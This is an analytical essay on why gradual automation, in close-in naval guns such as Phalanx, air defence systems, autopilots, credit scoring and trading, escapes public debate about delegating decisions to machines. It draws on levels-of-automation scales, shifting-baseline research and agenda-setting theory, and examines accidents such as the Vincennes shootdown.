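# Why Incremental Automation Escapes the Scrutiny That New Technologies Attract

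## The puzzle: decisions that moved to machines with little debate

Incremental automation is the transfer of decisions from people to machines through many small changes to systems already in use. Navies, airlines, banks and stock exchanges have all automated decisions this way since the Second World War. Regulators examined most of these systems for safety or fairness. People seem to have argued publicly much less often about whether a machine should make the decision at all, although newer and more conspicuous technologies have provoked that argument.

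Weapons show the contrast most plainly. In 1980 the US Navy installed a gun called Phalanx on the aircraft carrier *Coral Sea*. According to the Navy's fact file, *MK 15* (2021), Phalanx can search for, evaluate, track and fire on incoming missiles and aircraft autonomously. Thirty-two years later, in October 2012, seven non-governmental organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in New York. They launched it in London the following April. By the coalition's own account, *Our first year of campaigning*, no government had expressed any concern about fully autonomous weapons until late 2012. Twenty states spoke on the subject at the UN Human Rights Council in May 2013, and that November 117 states agreed to begin formal talks, which are still going on. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports from Geneva that on 21 November 2026 states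 agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", because Russia would not accept the word "negotiate".

The campaigners were concerned with future weapons. Human Rights Watch set out their case in *Losing Humanity* (2012), which said that fully autonomous weapons "do not yet exist" and called automatic defences against incoming munitions "precursors". At the campaign's launch, Human Rights Watch (2013) published a call for a ban before "investments, technological momentum, and new military doctrine make it impossible to stop". Some of that momentum was already decades old. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) counted at least 30 countries that had, or were developing, defensive systems able to choose and engage targets under human supervision.

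A small group of soldiers, roboticists, lawyers and philosophers had argued about autonomous weapons for years, and some of them founded a committee for robot arms control in 2009. But in 2010 Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, complained that human rights and humanitarian organisations had left the matter "almost entirely unexamined".

### What delegation means

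*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as a device or system performing by itself a function that a person used to perform. Delegation is narrower and means handing a decision, or part of one, from a person to a machine. Power steering automates some of the work of turning a car but delegates almost nothing, since the driver still chooses where to go.

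A machine's intelligence matters less than one might expect. Scharre and Horowitz separate three things that people conflate under the word "autonomy": the machine's relationship to the person in charge, its complexity, and the kind of task it performs. A toaster and a landmine are both simple machines that work without supervision once someone has set them, and they differ only in the task. Phalanx likewise did not need anything a computer scientist today would call intelligence to take over a decision to fire.

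Delegation also doesn't always reduce people's control. Scharre and Horowitz argue that guided bombs and missiles gave commanders more say over what they hit, because a person still picked the target and the automation only corrected the aim. Their earliest example is the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War, which ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. The submarine's crew had chosen a particular ship. By contrast, whoever launched the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the United States held in its arsenal in the 1980s, knew only what class of target it would look for, and the missile searched until it found one. The distinction is clear in principle, but engineers can move a weapon across it gradually by making it search for longer and over a wider area.

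### Ten levels and four functions

Engineers had a vocabulary for such differences of degree long before the public argument began. In 1978, the year Phalanx went into production, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how operators should share control of undersea vehicles with a computer. It proposed a scale of ten levels, from a person who does everything to a computer that does everything. The table follows the wording that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens gave the scale in 2000, and shows an imaginary loan desk at each level.

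| Level | What the computer does | At the loan desk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The officer reads the application, weighs it and decides |
| 2 | Offers a full set of alternatives | The screen lists every option: refuse, lend, lend less, charge more, ask for a guarantor |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen shows the two or three options that suit this applicant |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen shows "lend, at the higher rate" |
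| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The officer clicks once and the program issues the loan |
| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | The program issues the loan at five o'clock unless the officer stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The officer receives a notice of each loan after the program has issued it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The officer can look a loan up but receives no notice |
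| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The program reports the loans that its own rules mark as unusual |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | No officer has any part in the loan |

Between levels 5 and 6 the meaning of doing nothing reverses. If the officer at level 5 goes home early, nobody gets a loan; if she goes home early at level 6, everyone the program favours gets one. In software the difference might amount to a timer and a default setting, and the bank would have a respectable reason for it, such as a backlog of applications. The same holds for every other row. At no point on the way up does anyone at the bank have to ask whether a machine should decide who gets credit. (The desk is an invention, of course. It shows that a bank could travel the whole scale in this fashion, and it is no evidence that any bank did.)

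The scale describes an arrangement but not how people behave within it. Suppose the officer at level 5 has a hundred applications a day and approves whatever the program suggests. One might call this nominal human control, because she formally makes every decision but almost always follows the program. Moving the desk to level 6 would then change very little, because the decisions had in effect already passed to the program without any change of level. Her override rate, the share of the program's recommendations that she rejects or alters, would reveal this if somebody recorded it.

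A single ladder also assigns one level of automation to a whole decision, a weakness that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set out to fix. They divided a decision into gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting, each of which can be automated to a different level. A bank might let software collect an applicant's records and calculate the risk of default without human involvement, while an officer still chooses whether to lend and a clerk still pays out the money. The bank could truthfully say that the officer decides, even though everything she knows about the applicant comes from the software.

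Fighter pilots have worked under such a division. According to Scharre and Horowitz, when a pilot fires at an aircraft beyond visual range, a computer identifies the potential target, usually from radar, and the pilot cannot see it. The pilot weighs the computer's data with the altitude, the speed and the general situation, then decides whether to fire, but cannot visually check the information the computer gathered and analyzed.

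### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate uses a coarser scale of three positions. With a person *in the loop*, the machine acts only when that person approves each action. With a person *on the loop*, the machine acts by itself, but the person can stop it. With everyone *out of the loop*, the machine acts and nobody can intervene. Levels 1 to 5 of the loan desk keep the officer in the loop, and level 6 puts her on it. Level 7 also puts her on the loop, but in a weaker sense, because she learns of each loan too late to prevent it, though in time to switch the program off before the next. Scharre and Horowitz concede much the same about defensive weapons, since an engagement may be over before the operator can prevent a mistake, though he can still shut the system down. From level 8 upwards, the officer is out of the loop for most purposes. The two scales match only roughly, and according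 to an article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, the question of whether to stay in the loop is badly posed because the real choice is about the level of automation.

The definition of an autonomous weapon has affected which weapons get debated. Human Rights Watch (2013) applied the term "fully autonomous weapons" both to machines that nobody controls and to those whose supervisor has so little scope to act that he is effectively out of the loop. The US Defense Department, in a directive of November 2012, used "autonomous weapon system" more broadly, to include weapons under human supervision. Scharre and Horowitz objected to broad definitions, arguing that autonomous weapons generally do not exist yet, so a definition that includes large numbers of existing weapons has almost certainly missed the point. Their position is sensible for people negotiating about future weapons, but it also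 excludes most weapons already in service from the debate, however much control their operators have already handed over.

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, think this is a serious mistake. They catalogued 28 air defence systems and concluded that, as designers gave the machines more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision. Passive supervision became normal through use, without any policymaker announcing it as a standard. The systems they studied closely had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft, so these cases are good evidence of how control can fail, but not of how often it does.

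### Three kinds of scrutiny

Scrutiny covers several activities, so it is usually false to say that a technology "escaped scrutiny". In a *technical review*, engineers and safety regulators check whether a system works as intended and what happens when it breaks. In *legal control*, legislators, courts and supervisory agencies decide what the system may do, how it must treat people and who answers for the harm. A *delegation debate* is a public or political argument over whether a machine should make the decision at all. For the loan desk, these would be a test of whether the program predicts default, a rule against discrimination, and an argument over whether a calculation should determine who can get a mortgage.

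An objection is about delegation itself if it would still apply to a machine that worked perfectly and broke no law. Much of *Losing Humanity* does not meet that test. Human Rights Watch argued in it that a robot could not distinguish a frightened civilian from a threatening combatant, an objection that would not apply to a robot that could. Schmitt and Thurnher, in *Out of the Loop*, credited the report with starting a lively debate, but they described the debate as one about lawfulness. Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, questioned delegation more directly. In IBTimes UK's *Global Campaign To Stop Killer Robots Launched In London*, she asks whether people truly wish to hand a machine "the right to take a human life", a question that no improvement in the machine would settle. When the United Kingdom told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that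 existing international law was enough, it did not address some critics' objection to delegation itself.

Legal review can, in principle, cover incremental changes to weapons. Human Rights Watch pointed out that states should assess modified weapons as well as new ones under the laws of war. But a lawyer can find that a modified weapon complies with those laws without considering whether a machine should choose the target.

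### A claim that could turn out false

The testable claim is that *when equal delegation is involved, small steps draw less debate about delegation than a visibly new technology does*. Equal delegation means that machines take over the same function, at about the same level, with about as much at stake. The claim is false if matched gradual changes have caused as much argument as sudden ones, or if conspicuous new machines have taken over comparable decisions just as quietly. It is much less interesting if secrecy or the number of people affected explains the lack of debate better than the size of the steps.

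By this standard, Phalanx and the killer robot are a poor comparison. Scharre and Horowitz note that supervised defensive systems protect occupied ships, vehicles and bases, fire at objects such as missiles and aircraft, and let an operator halt them. Killer robots may have drawn more debate because they were worse, since campaigners feared machines that would go out and hunt people.

The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile is a closer match. It was an offensive weapon that selected its own target with no human on the loop, and the ships it was built to hit had crews. If the campaign's history is right, no government objected to that kind of delegation while the missile was in service. But the campaign had an interest in presenting itself as the first to raise the issue, and few outsiders can have known during the Cold War how such a missile found its target. The case therefore supports the claim,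 though secrecy may explain the lack of objections.

Four histories seem to fit the pattern. Close-in weapons such as Phalanx took over the decision to fire because an incoming missile leaves a crew almost no time to react. Autopilots began by holding an aircraft steady and now play a part in every phase of an airline flight. Carmakers have followed with functions that maintain a car's speed, its distance from the car ahead and its position in the lane. In consumer lending, statistical scores replaced much of the loan officer's judgement, though the officer often stayed in place. In financial markets, programs that at first helped traders carry out their orders came to decide what to buy and sell, and when.

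These four cases are among the first that anyone looking for quiet automation would think of, which is a reason for caution. They cannot show that small steps cause the lack of debate, because the same four would turn up if people hardly ever debated delegation, whatever the pace. Separating the two explanations requires a comparison with cases where gradual automation did start an argument. Hindsight also makes each series look more like a single movement, because we know its later stages. The engineers who improved an autopilot in one decade did not think of their work as the fourth step of ten. Systems that people halted early, perhaps after exactly this kind of debate, left no long series to notice. A missing debate is also hard to document. Someone who searched only government speeches in 2009 would have found nothing about autonomous weapons, although a few specialists were already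 founding a committee to control them that year.

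## Why slow change fails to hold attention

If small steps do draw less debate, one reason may be that people judge each step against the recent past. Daniel Pauly, a fisheries biologist, named this habit in 1995 in a one-page essay, *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries*. He argued that fisheries scientists treat the stocks they found at the start of their careers as normal and measure decline from there. Their successors start from the smaller stock, so they don't count the earlier decline. Pauly mentioned a colleague's grandfather who complained in the 1920s about bluefin tuna tangling themselves in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden. Bluefin later disappeared from those waters, and a biologist who had never heard such stories would not have known they were missing.

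A baseline can shift without anyone forgetting. A loan officer who joined her bank after it installed a scoring program would regard the program as part of the job, however good her memory. But Pauly reasoned from anecdotes, as he acknowledged in his title, and his mechanism shifts the baseline only as fast as new people replace those who retire.

### How quickly people get used to things

Baselines can also move within one person's life. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, estimated how fast, using 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the posts about weather in each county and week, and compared the counts with that county's temperatures over the previous 15 years. People commented more on weather that was unusual for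 the place and season, but they stopped remarking on unusual cold once it had returned for more than five years in a row. They stopped remarking on unusual heat even sooner, although the estimate for heat is less precise.

From these figures Moore and colleagues worked out the baseline that people seem to use, which is a weighted average of the temperatures of two to eight years ago:

*B* = *w*₂*T*₂ + *w*₃*T*₃ + … + *w*₈*T*₈

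*T*₂ is the temperature in the same week two years ago, *T*₃ the temperature three years ago, and so on. The weights add up to one and are largest for the years from two to four years ago.

Steady change never seems to add up when people judge it against a baseline that follows behind like this. Suppose something rises by *r* each year, and people compare it with a baseline that lies on average *L* years back. The rise they perceive is always *r* × *L*, while the true rise after *t* years is *r* × *t*. If a bank handed one more percentage point of its lending decisions to a program every year, and its staff used a baseline four years old, they would perceive a four-point rise in both the fifth year and the fiftieth. The four-year figure is only illustrative, since nobody has estimated *L* for automation. By the same arithmetic, people should notice fast automation more readily than slow automation,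 even when both end in the same place. Moore and colleagues ran a similar calculation for the climate, using 40 simulations of a century of high emissions. Temperatures stayed only slightly above the shifting baseline throughout, and about a quarter of years would seem cooler than people expected.

People can stop talking about unusual weather without having adapted to it. Moore and colleagues measured the mood of messages that did not mention weather and found that unusual cold and humid heat made them gloomier. This effect persisted after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on the temperature. People may likewise stop mentioning automation that they still dislike, so their silence does not necessarily mean they accept it.

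The study is limited to average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues suspect that storms, floods and fires are harder to get used to. It also measures what people say on Twitter, which may differ from what they believe. Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* cautioned that the study does not establish whether the loss of interest affects what people think about climate change. Moore and colleagues did find that differences between counties in belief in climate change were correlated with temperatures measured against the shifting baseline, but they presented this result as preliminary.

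They called their result a "boiling frog" effect, after the story that a frog will leap out of boiling water but sit still in a pan that warms slowly until it dies. They also called the story apocryphal, and it is false of frogs. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz heated frogs slowly and found that an intact frog struggled to get out, while one whose brain he had removed stayed where it was. A few of his contemporaries heated the water even more slowly and reported otherwise. But Victor Hutchison, a zoologist who specialised in the heat tolerance of amphibians and reptiles, agreed with Goltz that a frog in warming water becomes increasingly active and tries to escape. These findings are only about frogs, so evidence about people has to come from elsewhere.

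### People whose job is to check

Gino and Bazerman's *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009) appeared to show that gradual change deceives even people who are supposed to look for trouble, such as auditors, regulators and loan officers. The 76 participants saw photographs of a jar of pennies, each with somebody's estimate of the money inside. To approve an estimate, a participant had to sign a statement that she believed it was accurate to within 10%. She then earned 4% of the estimate, but one time in ten a computer checked it, and she lost $5 if it was outside that margin. The jar always held about $10. Half the participants saw correct estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to about $14. The other half saw estimates rise by about 40 cents a round to the same $14. Both groups saw identical figures over the last six rounds, but the slow-rise group approved 52% of them, against 24% for the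 group that saw the jump.

Three more studies gave similar results. In one, participants made their own estimates after approving other people's, and those who had seen the slow rise guessed $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 in the other group. Their own sense of the jar's value had risen, though nowhere near as far as $14. In another, the slow rise roughly doubled approvals, from 16% to 31%, even among participants who received a flat fee and gained nothing by approving a false figure. In the last study, Gino and Bazerman paid people a dollar for every correct judgement, and approvals of the false figures fell to 19% after the slow rise and 3% after the jump.

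The penny-jar research would have been the best laboratory evidence that gradual change gets past people who check, but it has not held up. Many Co-Authors' *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, a web page about the data behind the paper, includes a February 2025 statement by Bazerman. He says he took part in a direct replication of one representative study, which did not confirm the original result, and that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He also reports that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had the raw data himself. The published figures were also a little odd. In the first study, approvals in the slow-rise group rose from 26% to 61% between the eleventh and twelfth rounds, although the estimate had fallen by a cent. The penny-jar research is therefore no longer a reason to believe that gradual change affects people who check, though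 one failed replication does not prove that it has no effect.

Research on people's own misconduct doesn't fill the gap, because its results are mixed and because cheating is different from noticing that someone else is cheating. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* summarises experiments in which people cheated at double the rate when the opportunities grew gradually. The association's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up* describes four studies in which people were more likely to pay a bribe when the chance came suddenly than when they had to work up to it.

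### The same trend, drawn two ways

A sounder experiment varied how a change looked and kept its size the same. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, reports tests on 799 people. As the researchers explain in *Informing the Boiling Frog*, some participants saw a chart of winter temperatures in a fictional town, and others saw a chart of whether its lake had frozen each year. The researchers generated both data sets so that the underlying trends matched. The lake group thought climate change had affected the town more. The difference was 0.40 standard deviations, so the average person in the lake group gave a higher rating than roughly two-thirds of the temperature group. The lake group also thought the temperature had risen more, although they had not seen any temperatures. The result held with real records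 of lakes and temperatures.

A follow-up with 398 people suggested a reason. Those who saw the yes-or-no chart were more likely to perceive a sudden change in the pattern, and they agreed more closely about when it happened. The researchers call this an illusion, since the trend contained no such break. So people may need a break, real or apparent, before a trend strikes them as serious. At the loan desk, a chart of the share of recommendations that officers reject would slope gently downwards, whereas a chart of whether any officer rejected one each month would switch from a row of yeses to a row of noes. But the participants saw the whole history on one page, while somebody living through the change sees one year at a time, usually without a chart.

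### When rarity makes people stricter

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* that vigilance can grow as well as wear away. In their first study, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the experimenters made blue dots rarer for some of the students. Those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Telling people to be consistent and paying them for it did not stop this. In the study closest to real oversight, participants played members of a research ethics committee and judged 240 proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the doubtful ones.

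Levari and colleagues also made blue dots rarer all at once, and participants widened their category of blue just as they had when the change was gradual. The widening depended on how common the blue dots were, so the speed of a change may matter less than the boiling-frog story suggests.

As an automated system improves, accidents often become rarer, and inspectors might then start to treat smaller and smaller faults as dangerous. Decisions by machines, however, become more common. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more frequent, people called fewer of them blue. By analogy, people surrounded by automated decisions might stop counting the milder cases as automated decisions. A society could then become stricter about safety while becoming laxer about delegating decisions to machines, which is roughly the pattern that navies, airlines and banks seem to show. This is speculation from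 an experiment on coloured dots, but it shows that people can grow more vigilant about faults without discussing who decides.

Even the tendency to judge faults more strictly as they become rarer depends on what people learn about their mistakes. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment online and analysed the answers of 51 people. As blue dots fell from 50% to 10% of the total, participants who received no feedback widened the category of blue, as in the original experiment. When they were told after each answer whether they had been right, they narrowed it. Lyu and colleagues think that people who get feedback notice that more and more of their mistakes are false alarms, so they raise fewer alarms. The same thing happens in searches for rare targets. In an earlier experiment they describe, people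 looking for guns and knives in simulated airport X-rays missed considerably more of them when the share of bags with a weapon dropped from 50% to 2%.

Someone who supervises a reliable machine is in much the same position as those screeners. Faults are rare, and she will probably be criticized if she stops the machine without good reason. She might therefore let more faults through even if her trust in the machine had not grown.

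None of these experiments involved a decision-making machine, so they bear on automation only by analogy. The analogy with baggage screening is fairly close, because a supervisor is also looking for rare errors. The analogy with weather is looser, because everybody can feel a cold week, but an applicant who is refused a loan by letter usually cannot tell whether a person or a program made the decision. For that reason alone, people could fail to notice delegation even if no baseline had shifted.

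### How an issue reaches the agenda

Many people can notice a change without any parliament discussing it. The specialists who founded a committee for robot arms control in 2009 had noticed, but a large campaign took three more years to form. For decades, political scientists have studied what happens in such intervals, though mostly in other subjects.

*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an article by the American economist Anthony Downs about public interest in the environment, describes a cycle of five stages. At first a bad condition exists and alarms some experts, but the public pays little attention. Then one or more dramatic events bring general alarm and confidence that society can solve the problem. Next, people realise how much a solution would require, especially from those who benefit from the present arrangement. Interest then declines as some people become discouraged and others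 bored. Finally, the issue lingers and attention returns only occasionally, while the agencies and programmes created during the alarm keep operating.

On Downs's account, gradual automation could stay in the first stage for decades, and attention would fade again even after a debate had begun. The argument over killer robots fits this fairly well, since campaigners' alarm has still not produced a treaty. Downs's last stage may also help explain why so many automated systems have had a safety review but so few have prompted a debate about delegation. An agency that outlasts the alarm keeps the job it was given during it. If that job was to prevent crashes, its engineers will check how each later step affects crashes, and everyone else may assume that someone is dealing with the larger question of delegation. This is an inference, since Downs did not discuss automation, and his stages are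 loose enough to fit many histories in hindsight.

John Kingdon tried to explain why some alarms lead to action and others don't. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he interviewed officials and others who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop more or less independently. Officials come to see a condition as a problem because of a statistic, a disaster or complaints about an existing programme. Specialists work out proposals, often long before anyone wants them. The political mood changes with elections or new people in office. A "policy window" opens when a pressing problem or a political change makes action possible, and an advocate with a proposal ready has to join the three before the window closes.

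Delegation is at a disadvantage in the first of these processes because governments publish statistics on crashes and loan defaults, but figures on how often people overrule their machines are rare. An accident can still open a window for policy change, but the proposals ready by then will probably come from engineers and safety lawyers and will be about making the machine work better. Moore and colleagues draw on Kingdon when they warn that fading interest in the weather may leave few windows for climate policy. In Kingdon's account, an election or the scheduled renewal of a law can also open a window, although Popular Science described windows as crisis-type events. Slow automation could therefore reach the agenda without a disaster, if somebody had a proposal about delegation ready.

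### Long quiet and sudden bursts

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), asked why policy in a field can stay almost the same for decades and then change within a few years. They called this pattern "punctuated equilibrium", a term from evolutionary biology. In their account, a small group of specialists first gains control of a field, helped by its favourable public image, and answers complaints with minor adjustments. Opponents who cannot win there begin to describe the subject differently and take it elsewhere, such as to a court or another legislative committee. If they succeed, others join in, attention draws more attention, and policy changes quickly before a new arrangement takes hold.

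American nuclear power was one of their main cases. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission and a friendly committee of Congress presented it as cheap and modern. Critics later presented it as dangerous and took their objections to the courts, the states and other parts of Congress. The industry's public image had worsened well before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, so the argument did not begin with a disaster.

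Baumgartner and Jones's theory suggests that specialists will treat small steps in automation as routine until an outsider changes both how the issue is described and where it is debated. Campaigners against killer robots made both changes. They spoke of machines that take human life, where many specialists had spoken of defensive systems, and they helped bring the subject before the UN Human Rights Council. But the theory also complicates the claim that small steps cause the lack of scrutiny, because it holds that long periods of little attention are normal in most policy fields.

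In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, by which he meant sudden, fairly rare events that are harmful or suggest greater harm to come. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public learns of it at almost the same time as officials do. The event leads to news coverage, and groups that want change use it to argue that existing policy has failed, while groups that like the policy try to present the event as an exception. If the first side prevails, the issue rises on the agenda, and new policy may follow, though often it doesn't.

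The flash crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes, fits the definition. A million loan refusals spread over ten years would not, because they would not happen on a single date and the applicants would not know of one another. One would therefore expect much more argument about automation that fails all at once than about automation whose harm is spread over many people and years.

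A sudden failure does not guarantee a debate about whether to delegate decisions to machines. Air defence systems had shot down civilian and friendly aircraft years before the campaign against killer robots got governments to discuss autonomous weapons. Birkland's comparison of disasters suggests a reason, since he found that an event did more to change the agenda when organised groups were ready to use it. Environmental groups were ready for oil spills, but hardly any established movement represented the many victims of hurricanes. After an accident with an automated system, investigators will look for a defect or an operator's mistake, and they will usually find one. The matter can end with a repair unless some group is prepared to argue that the machine should not have been making the decision.

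### The novelty trap

The work of Downs, Kingdon, Baumgartner and Jones, and Birkland applies to automation by analogy. Steve Rayner, an anthropologist who studied science and public policy, wrote about new technologies directly. *The Novelty Trap* (2004) describes how their promoters contradict themselves. To win research money and investors, they first say that a technology is radically new. When people then wonder whether something so new might have unknown dangers, the promoters reply that it is a small extension of familiar practice and that existing rules will cover it. The public has now heard both stories and has reason to distrust the promoters.

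Companies patented genetically modified crops as inventions, while supporters assured worried shoppers that farmers had been altering plants for thousands of years. Both claims were partly true, but together they sounded contradictory.

Incremental automation can avoid the trap Rayner describes because its promoters may never need to call it revolutionary. A navy that improves a gun, or a bank that updates its lending software, can often pay for the work out of its ordinary budget without having to impress anyone, so the public hears only the reassuring description. Rayner's argument applies directly to technologies that their makers advertise as new, and only by extension to incremental changes like these. He was also explaining controversies, and we can't tell from controversies how often promoters call something revolutionary without anyone objecting.

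His account suggests that how much debate follows a new technology may depend more on how its promoters describe it than on how large a step it is. Promoters have some freedom in choosing that description. A company could tell investors that its software will replace loan officers and tell a regulator that the same software is the next version of a product already in use. A large step that its makers describe as an upgrade should still cause an argument if size alone explains the silence around small steps, but should pass as quietly as a small one if the description explains it.

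## Close-in weapons: rules written around systems already in service

Phalanx continued a long series of improvements to naval guns, so the US Navy never had to present it as revolutionary. Bode and Watts trace the series to the years between the world wars, when faster aircraft left gunners less time to work out where to aim. In the Second World War, a gunner with the US Navy's Mark 14 sight still followed the enemy plane by hand, while the sight corrected for the distance the plane would fly before the shells arrived. Supersonic aircraft and guided missiles then left gunners even less time. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet missiles that flew low over the water, and the United States developed Phalanx in the following decade. By 2017 its manufacturers had built more than 850 for over twenty states.

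### How Phalanx fires

Phalanx is a six-barrelled gun with two radars under a white dome. One radar searches the sky and the sea's surface for anything approaching. When it detects something, a computer works out the object's course and speed and compares them with limits that the crew has set. The object counts as a threat if it is heading for the ship fast enough, but not if it is flying away. The other radar follows the target while the computer predicts where it will be when the bullets arrive. The gun fires 50 to 75 rounds a second, depending on the version. The radar tracks the bullets as well as the target, so the computer can correct the aim during the burst. The computer then determines whether the gun has destroyed the target and either keeps firing or turns to the next one.

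In manual mode, the machine searches, evaluates and tracks, and an operator "in the loop" decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the operator is "on the loop" and makes the important choices beforehand, by setting the limits and switching the mode on. She then watches and can order the gun to hold fire. Bode and Watts add that the difference can vanish in practice. An operator with a few seconds to approve an attack has, in effect, little more than a brief chance to veto it.

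Official assurances about human control can be true of a weapon in either manual or automatic mode. In November 2014 Lord Astor of Hever, answering for the British Ministry of Defence, told Parliament that a person authorised every release of weapons in British operations. He conceded that a few defensive systems such as Phalanx could acquire a target without a person, but said that someone still had to authorise them to fire. In manual mode that means approving a particular shot, while in automatic mode it presumably means switching the system on before anyone knows what it will shoot at.

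Letting the gun fire by itself makes sense because the crew has so little time to react. Phalanx is effective to roughly 1,500 metres. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, crosses that distance in five seconds, and one at 850 metres a second takes less than two. Nobody can study a radar screen, consider whether the contact might be friendly and press a button in that time. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors while the ship's Phalanx was in standby mode. In January 2024 the destroyer USS *Gravely* used Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile. A crew under attack could reasonably object to a rule that required a human decision for each shot.

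Automatic mode has its own failures. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS *Missouri* released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an incoming missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS *Jarrett*, was in automatic mode. It targeted the cloud and fired, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*. The supervisor could in principle have stopped the gun, but a burst lasts only a second or two.

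### Twenty-eight systems and an unspoken norm

Phalanx is one of the simpler weapons in Bode and Watts's catalogue of 28 systems. Eleven are close-in weapons, 11 defend a wider area, such as Patriot and Iron Dome, and six intercept ballistic missiles. At least 60 states have operated one or more of them. Bode and Watts recorded each system's upgrades over time and the functions that machines perform. Where they could find the figures, they also recorded the time between detecting a target and firing, and the number of targets the system can handle at once. Both are indirect measures of how much scope a person has to intervene.

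Five of the close-in systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly respond in about six seconds in automatic mode. Russia's S-400, a long-range system, takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. People who helped design India's missile shield have described it as so automated that a person might be needed only to call off an interception. John Hawley, an American engineering psychologist who has studied Patriot for decades, thinks ballistic missile defence is too complex and fast for a person to take direct part in each engagement.

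Much of this information comes from manufacturers' brochures, defence ministries and the trade press. A company selling a missile system has an incentive to advertise a short response time, and Bode and Watts treat their entries as indicative. They also point out that a navy may rarely use a system's automatic mode, and that rules of engagement are mostly secret and change with the conflict. The catalogue is therefore better evidence of the systems' capabilities than of how crews use them.

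Not every upgrade has reduced the operator's role. The French Crotale system gained an infrared camera that shows whether a blip on the radar is a military aircraft or a toy drone and, according to its maker, can tell a Finnish aircraft from a Russian one. That gives the operator better grounds for a decision. Still, the systems in the catalogue have generally come to do more of the work and their crews less, mainly through successive upgrades, many of them to software.

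Bode and Watts mainly argue that these upgrades changed people's expectations. They define a norm as an understanding of what is appropriate, which may hold only within a particular group. As they see it, militaries gave operators a smaller role because the threats were fast, trained crews for that role and sold the systems abroad. Over the years, having a person watch a screen and be able to press "stop" came to seem an appropriate level of human control. Few people outside the armed forces had occasion to dispute that.

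The rival standard is *meaningful human control*, a phrase that Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced in 2013. It means roughly that people must understand a use of force and be able to shape and stop it, although states still disagree about the details. Bode and Watts think it requires an operator to know how the system picks targets, including its weaknesses, to understand the situation around her, and to have enough time and knowledge to question the system's choice instead of merely trusting it. They doubt that even well-trained operators of many air defence systems meet these conditions in automatic mode.

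The evidence for the norm is weaker than the evidence for the upgrades. An unspoken norm leaves few documents, and a navy might keep its guns on automatic because they work, without any view about how much control is appropriate in general. To show that practice shaped the standard, one would want evidence that people writing rules used existing weapons to judge what was acceptable. The American directive on autonomous weapons was written this way, but accidents with these systems came first and might have led to different rules.

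### What the inquiries changed

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles and can track more than a hundred targets. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Crew members mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them. About seven minutes after take-off, the captain authorised the launch of two missiles.

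Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code. He concluded that the system had worked as designed and that stress had led the crew to distort what it showed them. He recommended better displays, particularly of altitude, and the Navy began a research programme on decisions under stress. The International Civil Aviation Organization ran its own inquiry, which dealt mainly with coordination between warships and civilian air traffic control.

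Bode and Watts suspect that investigators in such cases blame human error because that seems more acceptable than questioning the automation. They have a point, since the crew had to interpret a complicated system within minutes during a battle. But a person decided to fire, and the machine's data were right, so one could reasonably conclude from Flight 655 that the crew should have relied on the computer more. People also chose to fire in the two later airliner disasters that Bode and Watts examine, over Ukraine in 2014 and Tehran in 2020. These disasters are evidence that a human decision can be a poor safeguard, but they don't establish that automation caused the deaths.

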